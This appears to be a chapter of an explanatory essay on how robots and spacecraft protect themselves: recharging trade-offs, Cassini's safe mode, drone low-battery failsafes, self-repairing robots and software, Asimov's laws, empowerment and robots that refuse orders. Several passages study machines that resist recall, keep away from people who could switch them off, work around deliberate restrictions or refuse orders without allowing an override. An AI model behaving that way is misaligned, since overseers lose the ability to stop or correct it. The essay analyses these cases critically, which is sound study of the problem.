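With a discount factor of 0.9997, the extra 42.5 seconds add 0.006 to the first shift, while all the later shifts together add 0.058, so the robot should go home. With a factor of 0.999, the robot should keep working until it stops, because the extra seconds add 0.0036 and the later shifts only 0.0004. The next shift starts more than two hours after the first one did, and by then work has lost over 99.9 per cent of its value.

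This result depends heavily on the full recharge. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that roboticists generally assume a robot should charge completely at every opportunity, which is often a mistake when work is urgent. With a discount factor of 0.9997, the best charging time in their model is 1,219 seconds, which fills about 24 per cent of the battery and allows less than nine minutes of work per trip. Starting from an empty battery, the robot earns 0.225 this way, compared with 0.124 with full charges. A robot with only one shift to work should charge for longer, about 2,873 seconds, because it won't get another chance.

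Partial charging also makes returning to recharge worthwhile in more situations. If each option uses its own best charging time, cycling is still better than exhaustion at a discount factor of 0.999, by 0.157 to 0.125. Wawerla and Vaughan found that exhaustion becomes the better option at 0.9979, where work loses half its value every five and a half minutes. With full recharges, this happens at about 0.99935, where work loses half its value every eighteen minutes. Requiring a full battery therefore makes the robot expendable in some jobs where partial charging would have made it worth saving.

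Wawerla and Vaughan tested their model in a robot simulator, on an office-like map with one charger and one work site. The best charging time for repeated shifts was 1,170 seconds, within 4 per cent of the prediction, and the switch to exhaustion came close to where they expected. Driving time in the simulation varied by up to six seconds, so the robot had to keep a small reserve beyond the exact 170 ampere-seconds. Both the model and the simulation use a constant charging current, but the current varies in real batteries.

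They suggest that an owner could raise or lower the discount factor to tune the robot's behaviour. This would be risky without knowing the value at which the behaviour switches. Near that value, a small change meant only to make the robot hurry could also stop it from coming back.

### The price of a lost robot

Wawerla and Vaughan write that a rational robot and its owner are "indifferent to the lifespan of the robot". This is true by construction in their model, because staying alive earns nothing and a longer life matters only for the work done in it. They contrast this indifference with Birk's measure of survivability and call it a key difference between robots and animals.

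Owners have a financial reason to care how long a robot lasts. A robot that works until its battery runs out stops at the work site, and the owner then has to pay to retrieve or replace it.

Even a small cost for losing the robot can reverse the result. In the example above where exhaustion is the better choice, with a discount factor of 0.999 and full recharges, its advantage equals 3.2 seconds of work at the start of the shift. The owner pays for the lost robot about 41 minutes later, when any sum counts for 8.4 per cent of its starting value. Dividing 3.2 by 0.084 gives a break-even cost of about 38 seconds of work. If the robot's work is worth 36 dollars an hour, that is 38 cents, and at any higher cost the robot should go home and recharge.

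Having a new robot take over makes little difference. Suppose the replacement starts when the old robot would have returned from charging. The owner then misses no later shifts and gains 42.5 seconds of work from the old robot's last one. This raises the break-even cost to about 43 seconds of work, which is still less than the cost of replacing almost any robot.

Some work is valuable enough to reverse this. If each second of searching a collapsed building were worth 1,000 dollars to a rescue team, the 38 seconds would be worth 38,000 dollars, which is more than many robots cost. Wawerla and Vaughan give rescue as a case for running to exhaustion. Their other case is a charger too far away to be worth the trip, and they mention NASA's Viking landers, which carried a nuclear power source to Mars and never returned. In these cases, owners might care little about how long the robot lasts. They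 would care more with a vacuum cleaner, and more still with a drone, which can fall on someone if its battery runs out in flight.

In ordinary work, an owner has good reason to want a robot that goes home to charge, because the robot can then do later work and the owner avoids the price of a new machine. These reasons hold even if the robot's survival has no value in itself. But when the owner has no more work for the robot and is about to scrap it, neither reason applies, and another charge is worth nothing to the owner.

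A fixed charge threshold can send the robot home too early, though the loss is sometimes small. If the Chatterbox turns for home at 15 per cent charge instead of the 1.7 per cent it needs for the drive, and then charges fully, it spends 31.6 per cent of its time working instead of 31.9 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9997, its total reward falls by about 6 per cent. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for a reserve against blocked corridors and inaccurate battery readings.

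The loss can be much larger when the work is spread out. In another part of his thesis, Wawerla simulated a robot that had to visit 20 randomly placed work sites and choose where and when to recharge. Fixed thresholds fell short of the best possible schedule by 47.5 per cent on average, and an adaptive threshold fell short by 12.8 per cent. A method from studies of animal foraging, which maximised the robot's rate of energy intake, came within 0.6 per cent.

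### Docking and battery swapping

All of this depends on the robot being able to connect itself to the charger. Milo Silverman and colleagues at the University of Southern California presented a docking station for this purpose in 2002 and reported a further test of it in 2003 in *Staying alive longer*. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, the Silverman group's robot went to charge when its energy fell below a fixed threshold, and then filled its battery completely.

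Whether the full charge was a mistake depends on how urgent the work is. Without discounting, a full charge is best in the 2008 model, because each round trip to the charger then supports the longest possible shift. But real jobs can pile up while a robot is charging. *Embodied Cognitive Science* gives the example of a robot that collects soda cans and stays at its charger so long that it can never catch up. The chapter calls this an irrecoverable deficit, and counts a robot as self-sufficient only if it can avoid one.

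Docking stations let a robot work longer between human visits, but its range is still limited. Robohub's *Robot teams create supply chain to deliver energy to explorer robots* (2016) describes one response to that limit, in which some robots bring energy to others that are exploring.

A companion robot's job is to keep a person engaged, but it may have to leave that person to charge. To balance engagement and charging on MiRo-E, a small animal-like robot, Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.

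Battery swapping instead shortens the time away from work. In July 2025 the Chinese manufacturer UBTech introduced the Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot that, according to the company, can change its own battery in about three minutes. If the Chatterbox could do the same, its cycle would shrink from 7,645 seconds to 2,785, and it would spend 87 per cent of its time working instead of 32 per cent. It would need two spare batteries on charge to keep this up. At a discount factor of 0.999, going home would also be better than running until the battery was empty, even with a full battery every time, because the next shift would start within minutes.

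Faster charging gives the owner more work from the same machine, but the owner loses a means of control when the robot no longer needs a person to charge it. Wawerla notes that a robot which depends on a human operator for fuel is subject to that operator's control. The operator can eventually stop such a robot by not refueling it. The owner of a robot that docks or swaps batteries by itself has to control it in some other way. Wawerla's example is the Mars Exploration Rovers, which gathered their own solar energy but moved only when mission control in Pasadena told them to.

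## Failsafes, safe modes and self-repair

Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for mission control to save a rover from a fault that would wreck it within minutes. Engineers therefore give distant machines *failsafes*, automatic responses that put the machine in a safer state when a fault occurs or a reserve runs low. A failsafe acts without waiting for the machine's principal to decide. Whether this weakens the principal's control depends on what the machine does afterwards and whether anyone can cancel the response.

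### Safe mode on Cassini

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn. Signals from the spacecraft, which went into orbit there in July 2004, took well over an hour to reach Earth. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the JPL engineer Paula Morgan gives the example of a valve that fails to close after the spacecraft has raised the pressure in its fuel tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth.

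JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) reserves automatic responses for spacecraft faults that ground controllers can't practically handle or that need action within two weeks. Controllers handle all other faults. They also diagnose every fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation, even when software responds first. The document lists Cassini among the missions using this engineering practice.

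A safe-mode event begins with a monitor, a piece of software that compares a measurement with a threshold. Many monitors respond only after a set number of consecutive bad readings, so that a brief glitch doesn't interrupt the mission. Cassini's engineers added one such monitor during the flight because cosmic rays sometimes tripped the spacecraft's 192 electronic switches. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, explains that it checks one switch per second and responds when three passes in a row find the same switch tripped. A full pass takes 192 seconds, so confirming a trip takes six to ten minutes.

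If the fault is serious enough, the monitor triggers the safe-mode response. This cancels the current list of stored commands, which on Cassini covered eight to ten weeks of activity. It switches off the science instruments and other nonessential equipment, and turns the spacecraft so that no part gets too hot or too cold. It then sets up a radio link through a low-gain antenna, which is slow but doesn't need precise aiming. After that, the spacecraft waits for commands.

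JPL's order of priority for a spacecraft is to make the hardware safe, then to receive commands, then to send data. These priorities can conflict, for example if the safest orientation for the hardware points the antenna away from Earth. But the spacecraft must be able to receive commands in the long run, whatever has happened to it.

A power failure needs its own response, because it could shut down the computer that runs safe mode. Cassini had three generators that turned the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity. If one short-circuited, the power system would disconnect all three, cut off every non-essential device, restore the voltage and restart the essential equipment. The main computer would then reconnect the working generators and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

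Safe mode also ends differently from a recharging drive. A robot vacuum cleaner goes back to work by itself when its battery reaches a set charge level. JPL's rules forbid a spacecraft from resuming an ordinary command sequence that a fault response has cancelled, so it has to stay in safe mode, for at least two weeks if necessary, until controllers have worked out what went wrong.

The drawback of safe mode is lost work. Cassini went into safe mode in November 2010 and stopped sending science data. JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft* reports that engineers did not expect full operations to resume before a flyby of Saturn's moon Titan on 11 November, though 53 more Titan flybys remained.

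Cassini could acceptably spend two weeks in safe mode on the long cruise to Saturn. Once there, it would need three course corrections on every orbit, and a long stay in safe mode could take it off its planned route. The original safe mode sent data at only 5 bits per second, so a megabyte of diagnostic data would have taken more than 18 days to arrive. In 2003, before Cassini reached Saturn, the engineers therefore added a second response that ran an hour after safe mode and switched to the large antenna. This raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second and cut the time for a megabyte to about 70 minutes.

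Morgan lists six Cassini safe-mode events up to the end of 2010. Cosmic rays caused two, and operators caused two more by leaving something out of their commands. The other two came from a misaligned star sensor and, in January 1999, an oversensitive setting in the software that controlled the spacecraft's orientation. Cassini never lost contact with Earth during the January 1999 event, according to NASA (1999).

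To keep designs simple, JPL's practice allows automatic protection against operator error or sabotage but doesn't require it. Cassini's monitors responded to the effects of a bad command, such as a missing pointing direction, without determining whether the people who sent it had made a mistake.

Newer spacecraft still use the method. In April 2025, NASA's Juno went into safe mode twice around the time of a single close pass of Jupiter. JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* reports that the spacecraft restarted its computer, turned off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth both times.

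### When no commands arrive

Safe mode is little use if the spacecraft can't receive commands from its controllers. Cassini carried a timer that counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If the timer reached zero, the software was programmed to respond as if the radio receiver had failed.

The fault response then put Cassini into safe mode and waited 15 hours for controllers to make contact. If they didn't, it began swapping radio components for their spares in groups, with five to seven hours between groups so that controllers could try each new arrangement. After about five days and 20 hours, it switched to the backup computer, which repeated the whole procedure. The response stopped only when a command got through, whereas JPL's other fault responses eventually disable themselves to avoid running forever on a false alarm.

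Cassini's most persistent self-maintenance drive therefore kept it able to receive instructions. Unlike a program that expires without renewed permission, this drive made the spacecraft more active after a long silence from Earth.

Controllers could also change the drives themselves. They could switch individual monitors and responses on or off with a software flag, and JPL's practice is that controllers should be able to alter thresholds without rewriting the software. A controller who thought a temperature limit was too cautious could raise it.

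### Why Cassini could not stop at Saturn

Going into safe mode during one manoeuvre could have ended the Cassini mission. To enter orbit around Saturn, the spacecraft had to fire its main engine for 96 minutes and slow down by 626 metres per second. Harwood (2004) reported in *Cassini 'go' for Saturn orbit insertion burn* that if the burn failed or ended too early, the 3.3-billion-dollar spacecraft would fly past Saturn into a useless orbit around the Sun.

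Controllers on Earth could not have responded to a fault in time. A signal reporting a fault at the start of the burn would have taken 84 minutes to reach them, and a command sent back immediately would have taken another 84, arriving 72 minutes after the burn should have finished.

JPL makes an exception for such critical events. Fault responses must ensure the event is completed, and the spacecraft's safety has lower priority until it is over. In JPL's *Cassini Spacecraft At Saturn's Doorstep* (2004), programme manager Robert Mitchell summed up Cassini's instructions as "Don't stop, keep going until you've put in all 96 minutes of burn".

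Fault protection stayed on during the manoeuvre. Spaceflight Now reported that the commands included routines to work around problems that might otherwise have cut off the burn. Julie Webster, the lead vehicle engineer, told reporters that the software would isolate a fault, fix it and continue without help from the ground. Under JPL's general rules, a critical sequence that has to pause for a fault response restarts by itself afterwards, while an ordinary sequence waits for controllers.

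The exception covered only what Cassini needed to reach orbit. Five instruments were also running during the burn, and project scientist Dennis Matson said the science sequence would stop if something went wrong. A single fault could therefore have ended the observations while the engine kept burning.

During the burn, Cassini prioritised its assigned goal over its own safety, as one would want from a machine that serves its principals. But the same change made it harder to interrupt. A designer can't assume that a machine with a weaker drive to protect itself will be easier to stop, because it may carry on with its task. The change was acceptable on Cassini because people had chosen the manoeuvre, prepared the commands in advance and limited the exception to a critical event. An order to stop also couldn't have arrived in time to be useful.

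### Drones that land themselves

A drone pilot can respond within seconds, so a drone's low-battery failsafe mainly guards against the pilot failing to notice that the battery is low or overestimating how far the aircraft can still fly. This makes it a better test of whether a failsafe should be able to override the person in control than a failsafe that covers for a delayed response.

*Battery Failsafe* describes how ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, responds to a low battery. By default, the failsafe triggers when the battery stays below 10.5 volts for more than ten seconds. The user can also set a minimum reserve of charge, and the documentation suggests 20 per cent. The recommended response is to fly back to the launch point, or to land if the drone doesn't have a good estimate of its position.

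The user can choose a different response, including none. One option, "Terminate", cuts power to the motors, much as an emergency stop does on a factory robot. But a drone without motor power falls, and the documentation advises against the option in most cases.

An ArduPilot drone stays in the failsafe's flight mode until the pilot selects another mode, which the pilot can do at any time to take back control, according to ArduPilot's *Failsafe*. The battery failsafe then doesn't trigger again unless the user has set a second threshold at a lower charge. A reasonable setup is for the drone to return to the launch point at the first threshold and land at the second.

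The IF800 Tomcat, a drone made by Inspired Flight Technologies, is preset to fly home at 15 per cent charge, according to the company's *Critically Low Battery*, and to land where it is at 5 per cent, according to the company's *Emergency Low Battery*. The pilot can switch out of either response, but each triggers only once.

The Chinese manufacturer DJI gives the pilot less freedom. Its Mavic Pro calculates its battery thresholds from its height and its distance from home. When it has only enough charge left to get back safely, the app warns the pilot, and the drone flies home after a ten-second countdown. The pilot can cancel this with a button. If the charge falls so far that the drone can only just descend from its current height, it lands automatically. DJI Tony, an administrator on the company's forum, told an owner after a crash that the pilot can't cancel this landing.

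| Drone or autopilot | Trigger | Response | Can the pilot cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot, first threshold | Below 10.5 volts for over 10 seconds, or below a chosen reserve | Returns to launch point (recommended setting) | Yes |
| ArduPilot, optional second threshold | A lower voltage or reserve | Lands (suggested setting) | Yes |
| IF800 Tomcat | 15 per cent charge | Returns to launch point | Yes |
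| IF800 Tomcat | 5 per cent charge | Lands where it is | Yes |
| DJI | Charge needed to get home | Returns home after a countdown | Yes |
| DJI | Charge needed to descend | Lands | No, but the pilot can steer |

DJI probably makes this distinction because of what the pilot can still do after cancelling. A pilot who cancels the flight home is less likely to get the drone back, but may still have enough charge to land it nearby. Once the battery can only just support a descent, a drone whose landing is cancelled will crash unless the pilot lands it anyway.

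DJI's method also delays the override for as long as possible. A drone descending at 3 metres per second needs 40 seconds of power to land from 120 metres, but only 10 seconds from 30 metres. The same battery reading could therefore force a landing at 120 metres but let the pilot keep flying at 30, whereas a fixed threshold of 5 per cent would be the same at both heights.

But the pilot may know of a hazard below that the drone hasn't detected, such as a lake or a crowd. DJI partly deals with this by letting the pilot steer during the automatic landing. On one of its models, according to DJI's *Phantom 4 Pro/Pro+ User Manual* (2016), the pilot can also push a stick to hold the drone at its current height while moving it to a better place.

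ArduPilot and the Tomcat let the pilot overrule the failsafe completely. This protects against a faulty battery reading, which could otherwise force a healthy drone into the lake. But a pilot who wrongly dismisses the last warning will get no further automatic help. Which design is better depends on whether pilots or battery sensors are more likely to be wrong, and none of these documents gives figures for either.

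### Robots that recover from damage

Cassini could switch from a failed radio to a spare. A robot without spares has to use the parts that still work, and it may first have to find out which ones those are.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, described a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body. It had eight motorised joints and sensors for joint angle and body tilt. The robot made a movement and recorded the readings. Its software then searched for simulated bodies that would have produced similar readings, and kept 15 candidate models.

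To choose between the models, the software looked for the movement on which their predictions differed most. Suppose three models predict that raising one leg will tilt the body by 4, 5 and 5 degrees, and that swinging another will tilt it by −10, 0 and 12 degrees. The first movement would barely help to tell the models apart, so the robot makes the second. After 16 movements, the software used the most accurate model to find a way of walking in simulation, which the real robot then tried.

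When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and developed a different gait. Sixteen movements is very few, since a robot that learned to walk purely by trial and error might need hundreds or thousands. But the robot did most of the work in simulation, and a gait that works on a simulated body doesn't always work as well on the real one.

In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and colleagues had a six-legged robot adapt to damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot was damaged, they used about two weeks of computing time to build a catalogue of gaits for a simulated, intact version. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Five possible values for each of six legs give 15,625 (5⁶) combinations, and the catalogue held the fastest gait found for each of about 13,000 of them.

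After damage, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its actual speed. If the gait did badly, the software also lowered its predictions for similar gaits, so the next attempt used the legs in a different way. The search ended once a tested gait reached at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the catalogue. For example, if the highest remaining prediction was 0.22 metres per second, a gait measured at 0.198 or faster would end the search.

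Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in five ways, including cutting the power to a leg and removing legs. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes. The new gaits were roughly three to seven times as fast as the robot's standard gait with the same damage.

The robot recovered so quickly because it didn't work out what had happened to it, but this also means the method can't distinguish an accident from a deliberate restriction. If a technician cut the power to one leg to slow the robot down, it would look for a faster way to walk on the other five. A goal of walking fast and a method for getting around obstacles would be enough to cause this, even without a drive to resist the technician. Bongard's robot would have the same problem, since its model of its body doesn't include why a part is missing.

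A robot could also replace lost parts with parts from its surroundings. In *Robot Metabolism*, Philippe Wyder, Riyaan Bakhda, Meiqi Zhao and colleagues (2025) built robots from identical motorised bars with magnetic ends, each of which could extend from about 28 to 43 centimetres. The bars could crawl towards each other and join into triangles, then tetrahedra (pyramids with six edges). One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which increased its downhill speed by more than 66 per cent. The robots could also drop a bar that had stopped working and attach another.

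This was mainly a test of the mechanics. It showed that bodies made from a few standard parts can grow and repair themselves, but not that a robot can judge which parts to take. The bars all belonged to one laboratory, so it didn't matter which robot ended up with them. In a warehouse where several companies kept machines with compatible parts, a robot could repair itself with parts that belonged to another company. Limiting it to unattached parts wouldn't be enough, because someone may have left them there for another machine. The robot would need some record of which parts its principal owned.

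### Software that repairs and protects itself

Software repair is usually simpler, because a computer can restart a failed program or copy it to another machine. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued that large computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to manage by hand. They proposed systems that would manage themselves according to goals set by administrators. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate without conscious attention.

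In their design, a program called an autonomic manager looks after each component, such as a server or a database, and repeats four steps:

1. Monitor: collect measurements from the component.
2. Analyse: work out whether something is wrong or soon will be.
3. Plan: choose actions that would put it right.
4. Execute: carry them out.

All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge about the system. Suppose a web server's memory use rises from 60 to 70 and then 80 per cent over two hours. The manager collects these figures, calculates that the memory will be full in another two hours, plans to move the server's users elsewhere and restart it, and then carries out the plan. A reactive threshold set at 95 per cent would have left only about half an hour for the move and restart.

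Kephart and Chess called the detection and repair of such faults *self-healing*. They used *self-protection* for defence against attacks and against failures that spread between components. Their paper set out a vision and a list of research problems, but included no experiment showing that a whole system could work this way. Parts of the idea have since become routine. For example, Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on groups of computers, automatically replaces programs that crash.

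Kubernetes also shows how self-healing can get in an administrator's way. An administrator might tell it to keep three copies of a program running, and later stop one by hand. Kubernetes then starts a replacement, because it only compares the number of running copies with the target, whatever the reason one stopped. To stop the program for good, the administrator has to change the target to zero. This is reasonable as long as the administrator knows about the target and can change it. The technician who disabled the robot's leg could likewise lower the speed the robot was supposed to reach.

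Self-protection goes further because it may involve rejecting an instruction. Kephart and Chess argued that an autonomic system should also protect itself from goals that are inconsistent, dangerous or impossible to achieve with its resources, and subject them to extra checks. Such checks could have prevented mistakes like those Cassini's operators made. But if a system can reject its administrators' goals, they need a way to overrule it when it is wrong.

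To do its job, security software such as the antivirus programs mentioned earlier has to reject some instructions. What manufacturers call *tamper protection* blocks unauthorised attempts to turn the program off, weaken its settings or remove it.

Windows has included tamper protection since 2019. The owner of a home computer can turn it off in the security settings. On a company-managed computer, the security team can control it centrally, so the employee using the machine may not be able to change it and might feel that the computer is refusing to obey. The principal is the company, which wants the protection to stay on even if an employee finds it inconvenient or an attacker has taken over the employee's account.

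A shutdown command looks the same whoever sends it, but the program can check who sent it and whether that person has permission. If the check is reliable, the program can block intruders and still obey the people responsible for it, so its resistance to interference serves them. However, if an attacker steals an administrator's password, the program will obey the attacker, and if the administrator loses the password, the program may lock out its rightful owner. Making the program harder to disable solves neither problem and makes the lockout worse.

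Strong protection can also make repairs harder when the protected program is at fault. Security programs often run deep inside the operating system, partly because this makes them harder to tamper with. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of these crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one by one. The technicians were authorized to remove the faulty file, but they first had to get each computer running well enough to accept the change.

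## When self-protection conflicts with an order

Isaac Asimov published a rule for this conflict in 1942, in the short story "Runaround". His robots obey three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to follow human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the others. Self-protection ranks below obedience, so a robot ordered into a furnace should walk in, provided no person gets hurt.

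Asimov's laws are fictional, but people who write real rules for robots still start from them. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* observes that later codes typically centre on the same three concerns of safety, obedience and self-preservation. Some researchers now give the laws' wording directly to machines. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes the laws among its hand-written "constitutions", or sets of rules for robots. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts them, along with Asimov's later law about protecting humanity as a whole, in a prompt that asks a language model to judge whether an answer is ethical.

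### Ranking or weighing

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous for it to approach. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself. One of the engineers also gave the order casually, so Speedy goes part of the way and then circles the pool.

Speedy circles because its brain weighs the laws against each other instead of ranking them strictly. If it followed the laws as written, Speedy would go straight in, because even a casual order outranks self-protection.

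Suppose the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a strength of 6 at any distance. The danger pushes it back with a strength of 10 at the pool itself, and the push falls by 1 for every 10 metres. The two are equal at 40 metres, so the robot retreats when it is closer than that and advances when it is farther away. This balance fixes only the robot's distance from the pool, so the robot can keep circling it.

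| How the robot decides | Casual order (strength 6) | Emphatic order (strength 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking, obedience first | Reaches the pool | Reaches the pool |
| Weighing, normal self-protection (5 at the pool) | Reaches the pool | Reaches the pool |
| Weighing, strengthened self-protection (10 at the pool) | Circles at 40 metres | Reaches the pool |

The engineers try to drive Speedy home by putting a corrosive acid in its path, but Speedy only changes its route until it finds a new balance. In the example, raising the push by 1 everywhere would move the circle out to 50 metres. Ordering Speedy to return also fails, because its conflicted brain can't accept new orders. Finally, one engineer walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law still overrides everything else.

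The failed recall is a more serious fault than the robot's failure to do its job while circling the pool, because a robot that can't be called back is out of control. A designer can avoid this by having the robot weigh its own safety against ordinary orders, but not against commands to stop or return.

Ranking every order above self-protection causes problems. Asimov's Second Law covers orders from any human being, so a passer-by could send a delivery robot into a river. A strict ranking can also prevent self-protection from having any effect. If the order is to arrive as fast as possible, a two-second detour around a hole conflicts with it, and the robot has to drive into the hole. The order needs some slack, such as "within ten minutes", so that the robot can choose the safest route that satisfies it.

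Weighing avoids both problems, but someone has to set the weights. In "Runaround", Speedy's makers got into trouble by changing one of them to protect their investment. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that much of *I, Robot*, the collection that includes the story, is about the unintended results of changing the laws' strength or order.

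### Handing over control

Ohio State University's *Want responsible robotics?* sets out three replacement laws that the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed in 2009. Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Under the second, a robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles, which is not the same as obeying them. It might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to get a superior's confirmation. The robot would therefore not obey the passer-by's order to drive into the river.

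The replacement for the Third Law requires designers to give a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it also transfers control smoothly to others. For example, Woods said in *Want responsible robotics?* (2009) that a robot should not drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge". *Science Fiction’s Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* applies the same idea to a Mars rover at a cliff.

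Murphy and Woods also thought that many robots had too little self-protection. They pointed out that a cheap robot vacuum cleaner could detect stairs, while many expensive robots could not look after themselves. Bomb-disposal robots relied on a remote operator, who worked with a delay and might be tired or distracted. Murphy and Woods favoured *guarded motion*, a technique from the 1960s. A person drives the robot, but its software blocks dangerous moves, such as driving into an obstacle, unless the person explicitly orders them. The robot can therefore delay a command but can't ultimately refuse it.

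Handing control to the operator smoothly depends mostly on when the robot alerts them and what it tells them. Suppose a robot moving at half a metre per second detects a drop 3 metres ahead. If it alerts its operator immediately and stops 1 metre from the edge, the operator has about four seconds to look at the camera before the robot halts, and can then decide whether to send it on. A robot that brakes without explanation protects itself just as well, but its operator may think it has broken down and restart it.

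Murphy and Woods accept that under these laws a pilot may be unable to override some protective commands when there is too little time to react, much as a DJI drone's forced landing overrides its pilot. Their requirement of a smooth transfer of control also assumes that someone is ready to take over. An operator who receives control one second before a crash has no real control, and the laws don't specify how much warning a smooth transfer requires.

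### Keeping options open

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes giving robots a quantity to maximise instead of verbal laws. People disagree about what "harm" means even in court, and a robot has a much poorer grasp of the word. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) describes the proposal as a bottom-up path, in contrast to top-down definitions of how a robot should behave.

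The quantity is *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. For a single step from state r, the definition is:

E(r) = max I(S′; A | r)

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is what its sensors read afterwards. I is mutual information, the number of bits the reading reveals about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a predictable result, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

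A robot on an open floor that can stay put or move in four directions has five possible results, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a narrow corridor it can only stay, advance or retreat, which gives 1.6 bits. Once it is switched off, only one result is possible, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore avoids being damaged or disabled, even without a penalty for either. The option of jumping off a cliff would add to its empowerment, but it wouldn't jump if that left it with fewer options.

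Salge and Polani use three versions of empowerment in place of Asimov's laws. The robot's own empowerment replaces the Third Law. For the First, the robot tries to maximise the person's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser that couldn't harm the robot blocked a person's path, and the person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam. For the Second, they use *transfer empowerment*, the influence of the person's actions on what the robot senses. This encourages the robot to stay where the person can affect it and to respond predictably, but it doesn't require the robot to understand or obey an order.

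Their simulations also show how self-protection conflicts with oversight. One robot had a safety mechanism that shut it down whenever it came too close to a person. Its own empowerment fell to zero inside that zone and was reduced nearby, because the person might step towards it. A robot guided only by its own empowerment would keep away from people who could turn it off. In a related video-game study, a computer-controlled companion also avoided standing where the player might shoot it, because its model treated all of the player's possible actions as equally likely.

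The game's designers reduced this by having the companion assume that the player would not kill it. A similar assumption works less well for an off switch, because people do sometimes intend to switch a robot off, and a robot that correctly predicts this again has a reason to keep away.

Transfer empowerment instead favors staying near the person. It was slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the edge of the shutdown zone, because there the person could choose whether to stop the robot. But the robot loses control of its position as the person gains it, so the designer has to decide how to weight the two kinds of empowerment. Suppose the robot's own empowerment is 2.3 bits far from the person and 1.5 at the edge of the zone, while transfer empowerment is 0 and 1. With equal weights, the total is higher at the edge, 2.5 against 2.3. If the robot's own empowerment counts double, the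 totals are 4.0 at the edge and 4.6 far away, and the robot leaves. A weighted sum has replaced Asimov's ranking, so the person keeps the final say only if the designer chose the weights well.

Salge and Polani present the method as a heuristic to guide a robot's behaviour alongside its main task, not as a complete account of robot ethics. Empowerment gets much harder to compute as the robot looks further ahead, but a short horizon can miss harm that develops slowly. They also consider a kill switch crude because stopping a robot in the middle of a vital job can hurt someone. This risk is a good reason to design a safe way of stopping the robot, but it only weakly supports letting the robot decide whether to stop.

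### Robots that decline orders

A robot that keeps its distance never has to refuse anything. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, instead built a robot that could refuse an order and explain why. They listed five conditions that an order has to meet before the robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now.
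4. Social role: it has an obligation to the person asking.
5. Permissibility: doing it would not violate a principle.

In one demonstration, a Nao robot near the edge of a table sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, and it replied that it couldn't because there was no support. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted this, and when the person gave the order a third time, it walked.

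The logic behind the last two conditions is short:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts a goal if it is obligated to achieve it and does not have permission to leave it undone. A separate rule permits every agent to leave unsafe actions undone, including those that might harm the robot itself. Walking one metre at an unsupported edge counts as possible harm unless the robot has recorded an exception, and the promise to catch it provides one.

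IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* commented that this switches Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot ignores orders that would lead it to harm itself. That is right about the rules, but the demonstration makes the robot look more accommodating than its rules are. The promise changed the robot's belief about whether it would get hurt, but didn't establish that the order mattered more than the robot. If the person had told it to walk off and break, the robot would have kept refusing, because the published rules have no exception for that case. This design would therefore fail in Woods's ledge case, where a human needs the robot to go over.

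The robot also recognises different levels of authority. It must act on a supervisor's wishes unless the goal is reserved for an administrator. In a related demonstration, the robot rejected an order because the person giving it lacked the right relationship to the robot. But the safety rule applies regardless of who gives the order, so even an administrator can't override it. A designer who wanted people to make the final decision could add an exception for an administrator who has heard the warning and repeats the order.

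The robot is easy to fool because its rules don't require it to check whether the person is close enough to catch it or is telling the truth. A supervisor could get it to walk off the table with one false sentence, but an honest supervisor could not, even with a good reason to sacrifice it.

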